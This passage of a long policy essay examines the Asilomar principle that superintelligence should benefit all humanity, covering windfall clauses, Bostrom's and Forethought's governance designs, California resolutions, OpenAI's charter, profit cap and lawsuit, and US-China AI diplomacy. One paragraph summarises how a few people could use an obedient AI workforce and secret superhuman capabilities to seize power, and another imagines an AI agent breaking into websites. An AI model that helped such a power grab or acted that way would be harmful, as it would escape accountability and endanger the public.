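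Another worry was that investors would prefer firms that had not signed, which would give the least public-spirited developers an advantage. The 2020 report suggested that signatories could pay in shares instead of cash. Larks replied that this changes little, because a company can issue shares to raise cash or use cash to buy shares back. Exempting later investors would solve the problem, but the founders of a new company could then sign, sell exempt shares in every funding round, and go public with the pledge covering only about 1% of the company. O'Keefe answered that the best option was probably for a firm to issue very low-ranking shares to a trust when it signs, while they are worth little.

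A windfall clause does not meet the condition about ideals. The 2020 report quotes Principle 15, on shared prosperity, which is the principle the clause fits best. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge that their proposal distributes profits but leaves control of the AI in private hands. Any shares a firm paid out under the clause would be non-voting.

### Does benefit require a share of control?

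The clause's wording doesn't require a developer or state to give the people who are meant to benefit a vote. A trustee can manage a fund for a child's benefit without giving the child one. But a court can remove a dishonest trustee, and probably no one could remove the owner of a superintelligence.

Davidson and colleagues describe how such an owner might escape control. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. An AI workforce could replace them and obey only the leaders of one institution. A few people could also keep AI with superhuman abilities in weapons development, planning and hacking to themselves until they were ready to seize power. The most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and even an established democracy would not be safe from them. Among other precautions, Davidson and colleagues want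 AI projects to share their best systems with multiple stakeholders, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

This suggests that the clause asks for more than sharing profits but less than sharing votes. The developer would have to reveal what its system is for, let others check, and give up exclusive access to its most powerful capabilities, but it could still run the project itself.

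Two recent designs go further and spread formal control. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, while people, funds and governments worldwide buy their shares. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", though current arrangements only partly match it.

 

A company might issue several classes of shares. In Bostrom's illustration, the first class carries one vote per share, the second ten and the third a thousand. Anyone could buy the first class, and the company could reserve the others for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Under this model, a company could sell shares to the whole world and still be controlled by a few people. If they held 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the lowest class,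 they would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread.

He defends the model mainly by comparing it with a national project. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American government project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence. He also estimates a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, and 0.96 for a national project in which every American has an equal stake. The coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same to nearly 1 when one person has everything.

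Most of humanity would own little or nothing in either case. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Charities, religious organisations and national wealth funds could buy shares for them, and governments could tax the profits. Comparing realistic alternatives is a reasonable way to choose a plan, but even the best one available may fall short of the standard set by the common good clause. Bostrom also intends his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and expects people may have to rethink governance afterwards.

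Forethought would put governments in charge, on the model of Intelsat, the organisation that set up the global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the system alone but chose in 1964 to share it. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so at least some European countries had to agree. The first agreement was temporary, and its replacement in 1973 limited the American share to 40%.

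In Forethought's 2026 design, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone, and the other founding members would share 15%. The suggested other founders are the remaining four members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Decisions about deployment, the release of model weights and the AI's basic aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

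This settles who chooses the ideals. But the nine founders, with only about 9% of the world's population, would have 67% of the votes, just enough to choose the AI's aims without any other country. Forethought gives the project the aim of developing advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" and concedes that the membership is unjust to most of the world's people. It defends the arrangement as possibly the only one that would give other countries a real say and still be acceptable to the United States.

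The design also reserves 10% of the equity for countries that agree to stop training frontier models of their own. Half of this is split equally among them and half in proportion to population. If the project made $1.5 trillion and every country qualified, their combined share would be $150 billion, or about $18 per person. The equal split favours small countries. If governments passed the money on, Icelanders would get nearly $1,000 each and Indians less than $10.

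Bostrom and Forethought differ mainly over what the first AGI project might become. Bostrom trusts property law because it is well established, and he hopes that the company and its government would limit each other's power. Forethought considers what would happen if the project gained a decisive strategic advantage and became a world government. Corporate boards were not designed to govern political power, and a chief executive with a superintelligence might ignore the board. Yet Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government to gain that much power, because the company's own government could take control of it first. The more sudden the advance, the less time a government would have to do so, and the more it would matter who had votes rather than who received dividends.

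Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, considers a still stronger form of shared control, in which a global agency would be the primary controller of AGI. He sees significant potential benefits and immense challenges. Bostrom doubts that those now in power would accept such a global project, or that one with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its work secure.

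### A firm, a national project and an alliance

The clause lets a firm or a state build a superintelligence alone, but it is less clear whether the developer's purpose matters or only what happens to the gains. "In the service of" and "for the benefit of" normally describe a purpose, which would rule out a project for national supremacy even if the country later shared the proceeds. Someone who cares only about results would let that project pass. The answers for three kinds of project also depend on how much sharing the clause requires:

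| Project | Sharing profits | Revealing the purpose and sharing access | Sharing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Passes with a binding windfall clause | Passes if outsiders can inspect and use its systems | Passes only if people worldwide hold real voting power |
| National project | Could pass through payments abroad | Likely to fail because of secrecy | Fails |
| Multinational project | Passes if everyone outside it also gains | Could pass, but members may keep access to themselves | Passes in part, unless every country has a real say |

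The weakest standard is easiest for a private firm to meet, since its directors only have to sign a contract and keep it. To meet a stronger one, the firm would need its government's cooperation. Bostrom expects that the host government might restrict sales of advanced AI abroad for security reasons. A company with shareholders in a hundred countries could then be unable to offer most of them its best systems, even if its charter committed it to benefiting humanity.

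A windfall clause is a poor fit for a national project because much of what a state gains from superintelligence would be military and political power, which doesn't appear as profit. The state could still pay other countries. Bostrom suggests that in a future of astronomical wealth, foreign aid worth a fraction of 1% of national output could give every living person the equivalent of ten solar systems. Recipients would be very rich but still have no say over the state that paid them. Secrecy would make even the state's purpose hard to check. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project while it was under way, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died.

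A multinational project reduces the danger that one government will use a superintelligence for itself, but its members can still favour themselves as a group. Forethought's design partly avoids this by giving outsiders equity, access to AI services and a promise to respect their sovereignty. Countries that keep training frontier models would get none of these, and the members would cut them off from trade in AI. This gives governments a strong reason not to race, but it also punishes people who may have had no say in their government's decision, and the common good clause does not exclude them from the people who should benefit.

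## Which legislatures, laboratories and researchers adopted the clause?

Nobody signed the Asilomar principles on behalf of an institution, so any institution that adopted the common good clause had to do so in a text of its own. A few institutional texts quote the clause in full, and others restate it in different words. Many more state only that AI should benefit everyone, which is poor evidence of adoption because people in AI often said this before 2017.

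### California's two resolutions

California's legislature appears to be the only one that has endorsed the clause. In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the State Assembly, introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215). The resolution (California Legislature, *23 Asilomar AI Principles*, 2018) quotes all 23 principles, including the common good clause word for word. Kiley said in Techwire's *How Should the State Handle AI Legislation* that his colleagues had considered AI only in a "fairly limited and narrow way", although he expected it to shake almost every area of policy.

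The resolution met no opposition. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) shows that an Assembly committee approved it 10–0, the full Assembly adopted it on 25 June, and the Senate adopted it 39–0 on 30 August. More than 60 of the Assembly's 80 members co-authored it.

A concurrent resolution creates no duties, which makes it easier to support. Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature* explains that such a resolution states the legislature's position or requests some action, but does not have the force of law and does not go to the governor. In ACR 215, the legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values for AI and related public policy. The only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to Kiley. A company in San Francisco could build a superintelligence purely for its shareholders without breaching the resolution, and the legislature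 could still pass a law that ignored the principles.

The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), calls the resolution "legislation" but says that the principles set no enforceable policies or regulations. It also quotes Kiley, who hoped the endorsement would reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI while making the benefits widespread. The common good clause allows a local advantage as long as the system is meant to benefit everyone. Still, it is odd to seek a competitive edge by endorsing a list that warns against building superintelligence for one state, although "state" there almost certainly means a country.

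After his re-election that November, Kiley told Techwire he hoped the legislature would build on the resolution in 2019. The next attempt to endorse the principles seems to have come only in June 2023, when another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced ACR 96. The text in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) is nearly identical to Kiley's, apart from newer signature counts. Those counts match FLI's current counter, so the list has probably gained no signatures since.

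ACR 96 passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023. Nine days later the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee, which is the last recorded action. CalMatters lists the measure as failed, apparently because the committee never acted on it, since no votes against it are recorded. Of the two resolutions, only the 2018 one passed both houses.

On the day of that referral, California filed a different AI resolution that both houses had adopted. According to LegiScan's *SCR 17* (2023), it affirmed the legislature's commitment to President Biden's vision for safe AI and to his administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". Senators may have thought one resolution on AI principles was enough, but the records do not include a reason.

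The briefing that Assembly members received on ACR 96 suggests that their interest was not in superintelligence. In that briefing, *ACR 96* (2023), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the measure did not specifically address the threat of human extinction, which leading AI executives had warned about that May. Principle 21, however, mentions existential risks by name. Hoover singled out safety, fairness, privacy and accountability in his own statement. The staff came nearest to the common good clause when they wrote that the principles encourage the use of AI "for the benefit of all humans and the environment", but that phrase describes Principles 14 and 15 at least as well. No organisation registered support or opposition, apparently not even FLI.

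### OpenAI's founding statement and Charter

OpenAI's founding announcement and its Charter resemble the clause, but neither quotes it. The announcement (OpenAI, 2015) appeared on 11 December 2015, almost 13 months before the Asilomar conference. OpenAI published the Charter, a statement of the principles behind its mission, in April 2018 (The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018).

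| Common good clause (2017) | Founding statement (2015) | Charter (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | "digital intelligence" | AGI, meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
| "should only be developed" | a goal for OpenAI's own research | commitments about OpenAI's own conduct |
| "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" | no counterpart | no counterpart |
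| "for the benefit of all humanity" | "benefit humanity as a whole" | "benefits all of humanity" |
| "rather than one state" | no counterpart | a promise to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" |
| "or organization" | "value for everyone rather than shareholders" | the same promise about power, and one to minimise conflicts of interest |

OpenAI's founding statement came before the clause, so it isn't evidence that the clause influenced OpenAI. The statement could have influenced the clause, though. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted it on FLI's website the day it appeared, and she later helped organise the conference. The statement's phrase "for everyone rather than shareholders" is very weak evidence of this influence. It has the same structure as the clause's ending, which Bostrom's sentence lacks, but "rather than" is a very common way to draw a contrast.

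The clause could have influenced the Charter, since several of OpenAI's leaders had attended the conference 15 months earlier, but the Charter's wording gives little reason to think it did. "Benefits all of humanity" is close to what OpenAI had written in 2015, and the distinctive phrase "widely shared ethical ideals" is missing. OpenAI does not mention the principles, and it describes the Charter as reflecting a strategy it had refined over the previous two years, so work on that strategy would have begun before Asilomar.

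The Charter also differs from the clause in substance. It applies earlier, since a system could outperform people at most paid work without outperforming them in practically every field. It binds only OpenAI, whereas the clause is addressed to everybody. Unlike the clause, it also includes a promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. But the Charter doesn't define "value-aligned", so OpenAI could in practice avoid the commitment by deciding that a rival's values were wrong.

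OpenAI has also changed its mind about what it wants to distribute. In 2015 it wanted to distribute AI itself. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it as saying that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy of that statement now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". An undated mission page, from when OpenAI had a full-time staff of 60, refers instead to spreading the benefits of AGI "as widely and evenly" as possible. The Charter promises "broadly distributed benefits" without mentioning evenness, and the common good clause doesn't require equal shares either. A company that kept the technology to itself and gave away much of the money could meet the Charter's standard more easily than the one from 2015.

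OpenAI has come closest to restating the clause in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026. Altman describes two possible futures, one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and hold power through it, and one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. He prefers the second and promises that OpenAI will resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". OpenAI (2026) repeated the promise in its public policy agenda that June. Altman uses the word "superintelligence", which does not appear in the founding statement or the Charter, and he worries about the same risk the clause addresses, that a few organisations will use it for themselves.

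Altman asks for more than the clause does on control, because he wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI instead of leaving them to the laboratories alone. He differs from the clause on ideals, because he wants users to have wide freedom to pursue their own goals without first agreeing on any. He reserves the right to change course, and can imagine periods when OpenAI gives people less power in return for more protection against new risks. He does not cite the clause, and his concern about concentrated power was already in the Charter.

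### Other laboratories and governments

DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, Jeff Dean of Google and Tom Gruber of Apple signed the Asilomar principles, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute says AI research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed the principles, but they did so as individuals. Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, appears to have quoted the clause in a company policy.

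Companies and governments mostly preferred to write their own lists. Yi Zeng and colleagues collected 27 sets of AI principles for *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), including the Asilomar principles and lists from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Sony, the Japanese government and the British House of Lords. A company that writes its own list can leave out a ban on developing superintelligence for one organisation's benefit, which would be awkward for it to adopt. The ban may also have seemed irrelevant to firms selling speech recognition and accounting software. No national AI strategy seems to quote the clause either, though there are too many strategies to rule it out.

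### How researchers treated the clause

The computer scientist Bettina Berendt quoted the clause in full in *AI for the Common Good* (2018) and compared how many people different principles are meant to benefit. She placed the clause's phrases "all humanity" and "rather than one state or organization" at opposite extremes, and took the second to mean only that "not all of the benefits should accrue to giant internet companies". On her reading, a company could satisfy the second phrase by sharing the gains with a few outsiders, but would still fall far short of benefiting all humanity. Berendt placed Principle 14's "as many people as possible" between the two, but thought it underspecified unless someone says what is possible.

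Allan Dafoe had attended the conference and worked with Bostrom, but he made little of the clause in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute on the norms and institutions that advanced AI would need. He cites the Asilomar principles in a footnote, as "some broadly appealing principles", without quoting the clause. In the main text, he writes that an international AI coalition should ideally have "some constitutional commitment to a common good", along with ways to assure the public that it is well governed and to convince outsiders that it is not a threat.

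This is close to the clause, except that the clause refers to "widely shared ethical ideals" as though people already knew what they were. Dafoe asks which values different groups could agree on and how to mediate between those that conflict, and he calls this the least developed part of his agenda. Since he thought these questions were still unanswered, he had good reason to cite the list only briefly.

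Large comparisons of AI ethics documents give a rough idea of how unusual the clause was. Anna Jobin and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the documents often promise to do good without defining it, and differ on who should benefit. Companies tended to emphasise their customers. Eight documents named "humanity", and two of those also named "everyone". One named "all sentient creatures", which is closer than the clause to what Bostrom had wanted in 2003.

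Jobin and colleagues cite only one document for the aim of minimising the concentration of power. It is probably OpenAI's Charter, because they also cite it for minimising conflicts of interest, which the Charter mentions and the Asilomar principles don't. The common good clause could arguably have been cited too, since it opposes developing superintelligence for the sake of one state or organisation. But the clause concerns who benefits rather than who holds power, so a benevolent monopoly could comply with it.

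Jessica Fjeld and colleagues compared a further collection of documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Fjeld said in the Berkman Klein Center's *Can AI Be Virtuous* (2020) that she was struck by how much the documents agreed on general themes, although companies, governments and advocacy groups had written them separately. Superintelligence is not one of the main themes in either comparison. This suggests that provisions like the common good clause were rare, but it doesn't show how many there were, because a document can mention superintelligence under a broader heading such as safety or human values.

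Summaries of the Asilomar principles can also omit the clause's distinctive parts. A glossary at Rutgers University reprints the Future of Life Institute text in full, below a summary that the university labels as unfinished. The closest statement in the summary is that people should pursue advanced AI only when its effects can be aligned with humanity's long-term well-being. It keeps "only" but drops the shared ideals and the warning about one state or organisation, so a company that put its shareholders first could accept it much more easily than the original.

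### Another set of Asilomar principles

In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. The conference's secretariat then adopted seven principles. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published them in June in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. The principles call for meaningful human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, for example, and for AI developers to assess dangerous capabilities before releasing a system.

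The sixth principle calls for international collaboration to ensure that "the benefits of AI accrue to all humanity" without deepening divides in security or development. This is similar to the common good clause, but Berke and colleagues do not cite the 2017 list or mention superintelligence. Unlike the clause, their principle also addresses the risk that sharing AI widely could help somebody build a weapon. They accept restrictions on dangerous capabilities, and want governments to also reduce the incentives for states and others to seek them.

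## Did the pledge change what its signatories and governments did?

There seems to be no public example of anyone making a decision differently because of the common good clause, such as a company turning down an investor who wanted control or a government sharing a system it had planned to keep. People often make such decisions in private, but there also seems to be no public example of a weaker sign of the clause's effect, a dispute in which someone cited it to attack or defend a project.

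A developer's conduct alone can't show whether the pledge had an effect. A developer that behaved well may have had the same aim before 2017, as OpenAI did, and bad conduct may be an occasional failure of a norm that restrains people most of the time.

### Three signatories with laboratories

The Future of Life Institute lists Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio among the principles' signatories. All three have since run AI laboratories.

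Hassabis already ran DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for more independence. One idea was a legal structure like those non-profits use, because the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Their reasoning is very close to the clause's objection to "one organization". Google ended the talks in 2021 and merged DeepMind with its Google Brain team under Hassabis in 2023. The founders' attempt is still weak evidence for the clause's influence. They had reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the 2014 sale, so they were worried about Google's control well before Asilomar.

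In February 2025 Hassabis and a Google colleague, James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights. At the same time, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. A developer could believe that democracies should lead and still comply with the clause, provided that the leading democracies built superintelligence for everyone. But Hassabis and Manyika wrote about who should lead and about supporting national security, an aim the clause does not obviously allow for superintelligence.

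Musk, who had signed the Asilomar principles, set up xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023 as a benefit corporation, a company whose directors have to consider the public as well as the shareholders. Thirteen days later FLI published its letter calling for a pause, and Musk signed that too. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status by May 2024. The status had required little, and a company can comply with the clause without it. But xAI had dropped a formal commitment to the public, and hardly anyone seems to have thought of the Asilomar principles when the news came out.

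Bengio's choice fits the clause best. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that works on safe AI, and said that non-profit status would protect it from commercial and government pressure. However, he has also said that the rapid progress of chatbots such as ChatGPT changed his mind about the risks. That was about six years after he signed, so the clause is unlikely to be the main reason he launched LawZero.

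### OpenAI's profit cap

Eight months after the conference, the worry behind the clause came up in a private argument at OpenAI. Its founders were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company that could raise more money than a non-profit. In a September 2017 email, which became public through a later lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever warned Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Sutskever added that OpenAI existed partly to prevent a dictatorship by whoever controlled such a system. He had been at Asilomar and Musk had signed the principles, so the clause was an obvious thing to cite, but Sutskever did not mention it in the email. The talks failed, and Musk left the board in 2018.

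OpenAI created a for-profit company in March 2019, under the non-profit's control, and limited what investors could earn from it. Its first investors could make at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. If a $10 million investment grew to $100 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the non-profit would get the other $99 billion.

Such a cap costs investors nothing unless the company becomes enormously valuable, which is roughly the situation the common good clause covers. Bostrom's suggestion that a firm share only its profits above a trillion dollars a year is similar. Of the financial arrangements at large laboratories, the cap was probably the closest to what he had in mind, but OpenAI cited its own mission and Charter as the reason for it.

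Tasha McCauley, an Asilomar signatory, later sat on the non-profit board that had the power to enforce OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all humanity. In November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive for not being consistently candid with it, and referred to the mission in its announcement. Altman was back within a week, and McCauley left the board. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves* (2024), an article for The Economist, she and Helen Toner, another former director, concluded that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. McCauley's experience suggests that even a duty written into a company's structure may not hold when staff and investors want something else. A principle she had signed as a private individual would have given her much less power than her board seat did.

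In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the non-profit keep shares in the company but give up control. Former employees and outside experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, objected in the open letter *Not For Private Gain* (2025). In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control.

OpenAI, a large laboratory, changed a decision because of a written commitment to the public in its founding legal documents. Charity law gave two officials the power to act on that commitment. The title of the open letter comes from the founding documents. California's legislature had endorsed all 23 Asilomar principles in 2018, but nothing suggests that this resolution played any part.

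OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in the recapitalisation it completed in October 2025, so an early investor whose stake came to be worth $100 billion would now keep all of it. The company now has an ordinary share structure, in which the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors. It will also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which replaces part of what it lost when the cap was removed.

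Altman had argued in May 2025 that the cap made sense when one effort seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong AGI companies. He may be right about the competition, in which case no company will gain a decisive strategic advantage and the cap would rarely have mattered. The cap was useful mainly as insurance in case he was wrong and one company did gain that advantage.

### The case for commercial structures

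OpenAI's main defence of these changes is that building AGI for everyone takes more money than donors will give. Altman testified in court in May 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). There is good evidence that the structure mattered to investors. SoftBank, for example, could have cut its 2025 investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

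OpenAI also argues that its success benefits the public because the Foundation owns a stake in the company and can spend more as the company becomes more valuable. The Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI.

The common good clause does not forbid profit, so both arguments are compatible with it, but they would justify almost anything. If more revenue always means a better-funded mission, no commercial decision can count as putting the shareholders first. A limit on profit, such as the cap, gave outsiders something definite to check.

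### What Musk asked the court to enforce

*Musk v. OpenAI* was the best opportunity so far for someone to invoke the clause. Musk, who had signed it, accused people who had been at Asilomar of turning an AI project meant for everyone into one that served its owners. In his first complaint, which he filed in a California court in February 2024 and later withdrew, he described an agreement to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity rather than for a company maximising its shareholders' profits. This is close to the clause's contrast between "all humanity" and "one state or organization". But Musk took it from OpenAI's founding in 2015, and he doesn't appear to have relied on the Asilomar principles in either lawsuit.

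Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk told the jury the case was very simple, saying, "It's not OK to steal a charity." According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he brought the federal case under the law on non-profit companies, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* lists his demands as up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and of OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the reversal of the for-profit conversion. Musk testified that he had given OpenAI $38 million.

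Musk's lawyers had good reasons to leave the principles out of his case against OpenAI. The principles bind nobody, OpenAI never adopted them as a company, and Musk's signature created no duty for anyone else. Musk could perhaps have used them as evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed in 2017, but this might have hurt him. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI replied that Musk had been content with a for-profit company when he thought he could control it. A pledge from January 2017 against building superintelligence for one organisation would have made his negotiating position that autumn look worse.

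ABC News reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the judge accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed Musk's claims. That left OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, on track for a stock market listing that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said could be one of the largest in history.

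The court did not have to decide whom a superintelligence should benefit, so its decision does not settle whether OpenAI violated the clause. It does show that a person who thinks a laboratory has betrayed humanity must base a lawsuit on a contract or a charity's legal duties, and that even then the lawsuit may fail.

### Governments that want to win

No national government signed the principles, so none has broken a promise. But Bostrom hoped that states would eventually write the common good principle into laws and treaties, and the wording of official documents gives some idea of how far they have done so.

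American policy has moved in the opposite direction. An executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to sustain the country's "global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, which is a universal aim, but also economic competitiveness and national security. In an order that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2025), Trump wrote that US leadership in AI would promote national and economic security and "dominance across many domains". A cybersecurity order published in June 2026 again referred to "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026).

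Trump has been blunter in person. WPLG's *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reported in September that he dismissed new guardrails because he didn't want America to give up its edge over China. Two months later, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), using his administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" because its laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

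Bessent's reason is defensive, and a country could seek a lead to protect itself without wanting to dominate anyone. But a superintelligence built for that purpose would still serve one state. Trump also wants to keep much of the industry at home. MTPR's *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) quotes him as saying that he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and that China should get only older American chips.

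How people justify breaking a norm can show whether the norm exists. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to the rule's own exceptions confirms the rule. A government that felt bound by something like the common good clause would presumably explain why its national project was good for everyone, or why an emergency excused it. Trump offered neither explanation, and evidently did not expect his audience to see anything wrong with one country winning.

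### Should democracies lead first?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more careful argument for a lead in AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by moving fast and keeping key resources such as advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei hoped this would eventually isolate the worst adversaries and leave them better off accepting the same deal.

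This plan comes closer to the clause than Trump's position does, because it aims for nearly everyone to benefit in the end. It still falls short because people in a country that refuses the coalition's terms would benefit less or later, and the clause makes no exception for them. Many of them have no say in what their government does. Amodei could reply that they would be much worse off if an autocracy led, and that only the leader can spread the benefits. That is a serious argument, but it works only if the democracies share their gains after they have won, when nobody can make them do it.

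Max Tegmark, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference, attacked the plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). His main objection was that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so a race to build it would be suicidal for both sides. He found this a more pressing reason to object than the political one, that the coalition would build superintelligence for its own members.

Chinese officials have used language much closer to the clause. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, presented a global action plan for AI in Shanghai and warned that AI must not become an "exclusive game" for a few states or companies, as the Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2025) reported. The clause names the same two actors. Li also promised to share Chinese know-how with developing countries, and China proposed an international AI organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

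There is no sign that Li took the phrase from Asilomar, and China had a selfish reason to use it, because American export controls were limiting its access to advanced chips. In the earlier example of two rivals competing for 100 units of wealth, the rival that is behind is always keener to share. The statement would be better evidence of a norm if China repeated it while clearly ahead.

### The talks with China and the White House accord

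After a summit in late September 2026, the United States and China announced further talks, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. According to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Experts expected the channel to cover accidents and attacks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested the channel might be used if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The experts did not expect the governments to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security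 Council official, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major. Bessent also said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, as The Straits Times' *Trump,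 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported.

Both governments could fully honor these agreements while each tried to build a superintelligence for itself. The agreements might prevent an accident or a war, which would benefit humanity, but neither government has promised anyone a share of what it builds.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is the nearest thing to an American successor to the Asilomar principles, since it is also a short, voluntary text that leading figures in AI signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the six executives who joined Trump: Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Musk had therefore put his name to both texts. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

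- internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave
- an internal team to check those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

The signatories want "a positive future for the American people and the world" and "a safe future for everyone", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). These universal aims explain why the controls matter, but none of the four commitments is about sharing benefits or limiting whom a system serves. The stated purpose of the controls is to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended". In Bostrom's terms, the accord deals with the control problem and leaves out the political problem. A company that built a superintelligence purely for its shareholders could pass every audit, as long as the system did what the shareholders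 intended.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord is still more specific than the common good clause, because an outsider can check whether a company has appointed an auditor. The signatories also acknowledged that governments might later turn the steps into law.

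The White House has also made "superintelligence", the clause's central word, harder to use. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it ordered federal agencies the same day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where legally possible, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If ordinary software counts as super intelligence, a principle that restricts its development will sound absurdly strict or meaningless.

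### A prohibition in place of a condition

The Future of Life Institute now makes a different demand. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which it lists beside the Asilomar principles, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both the statement and the principles.

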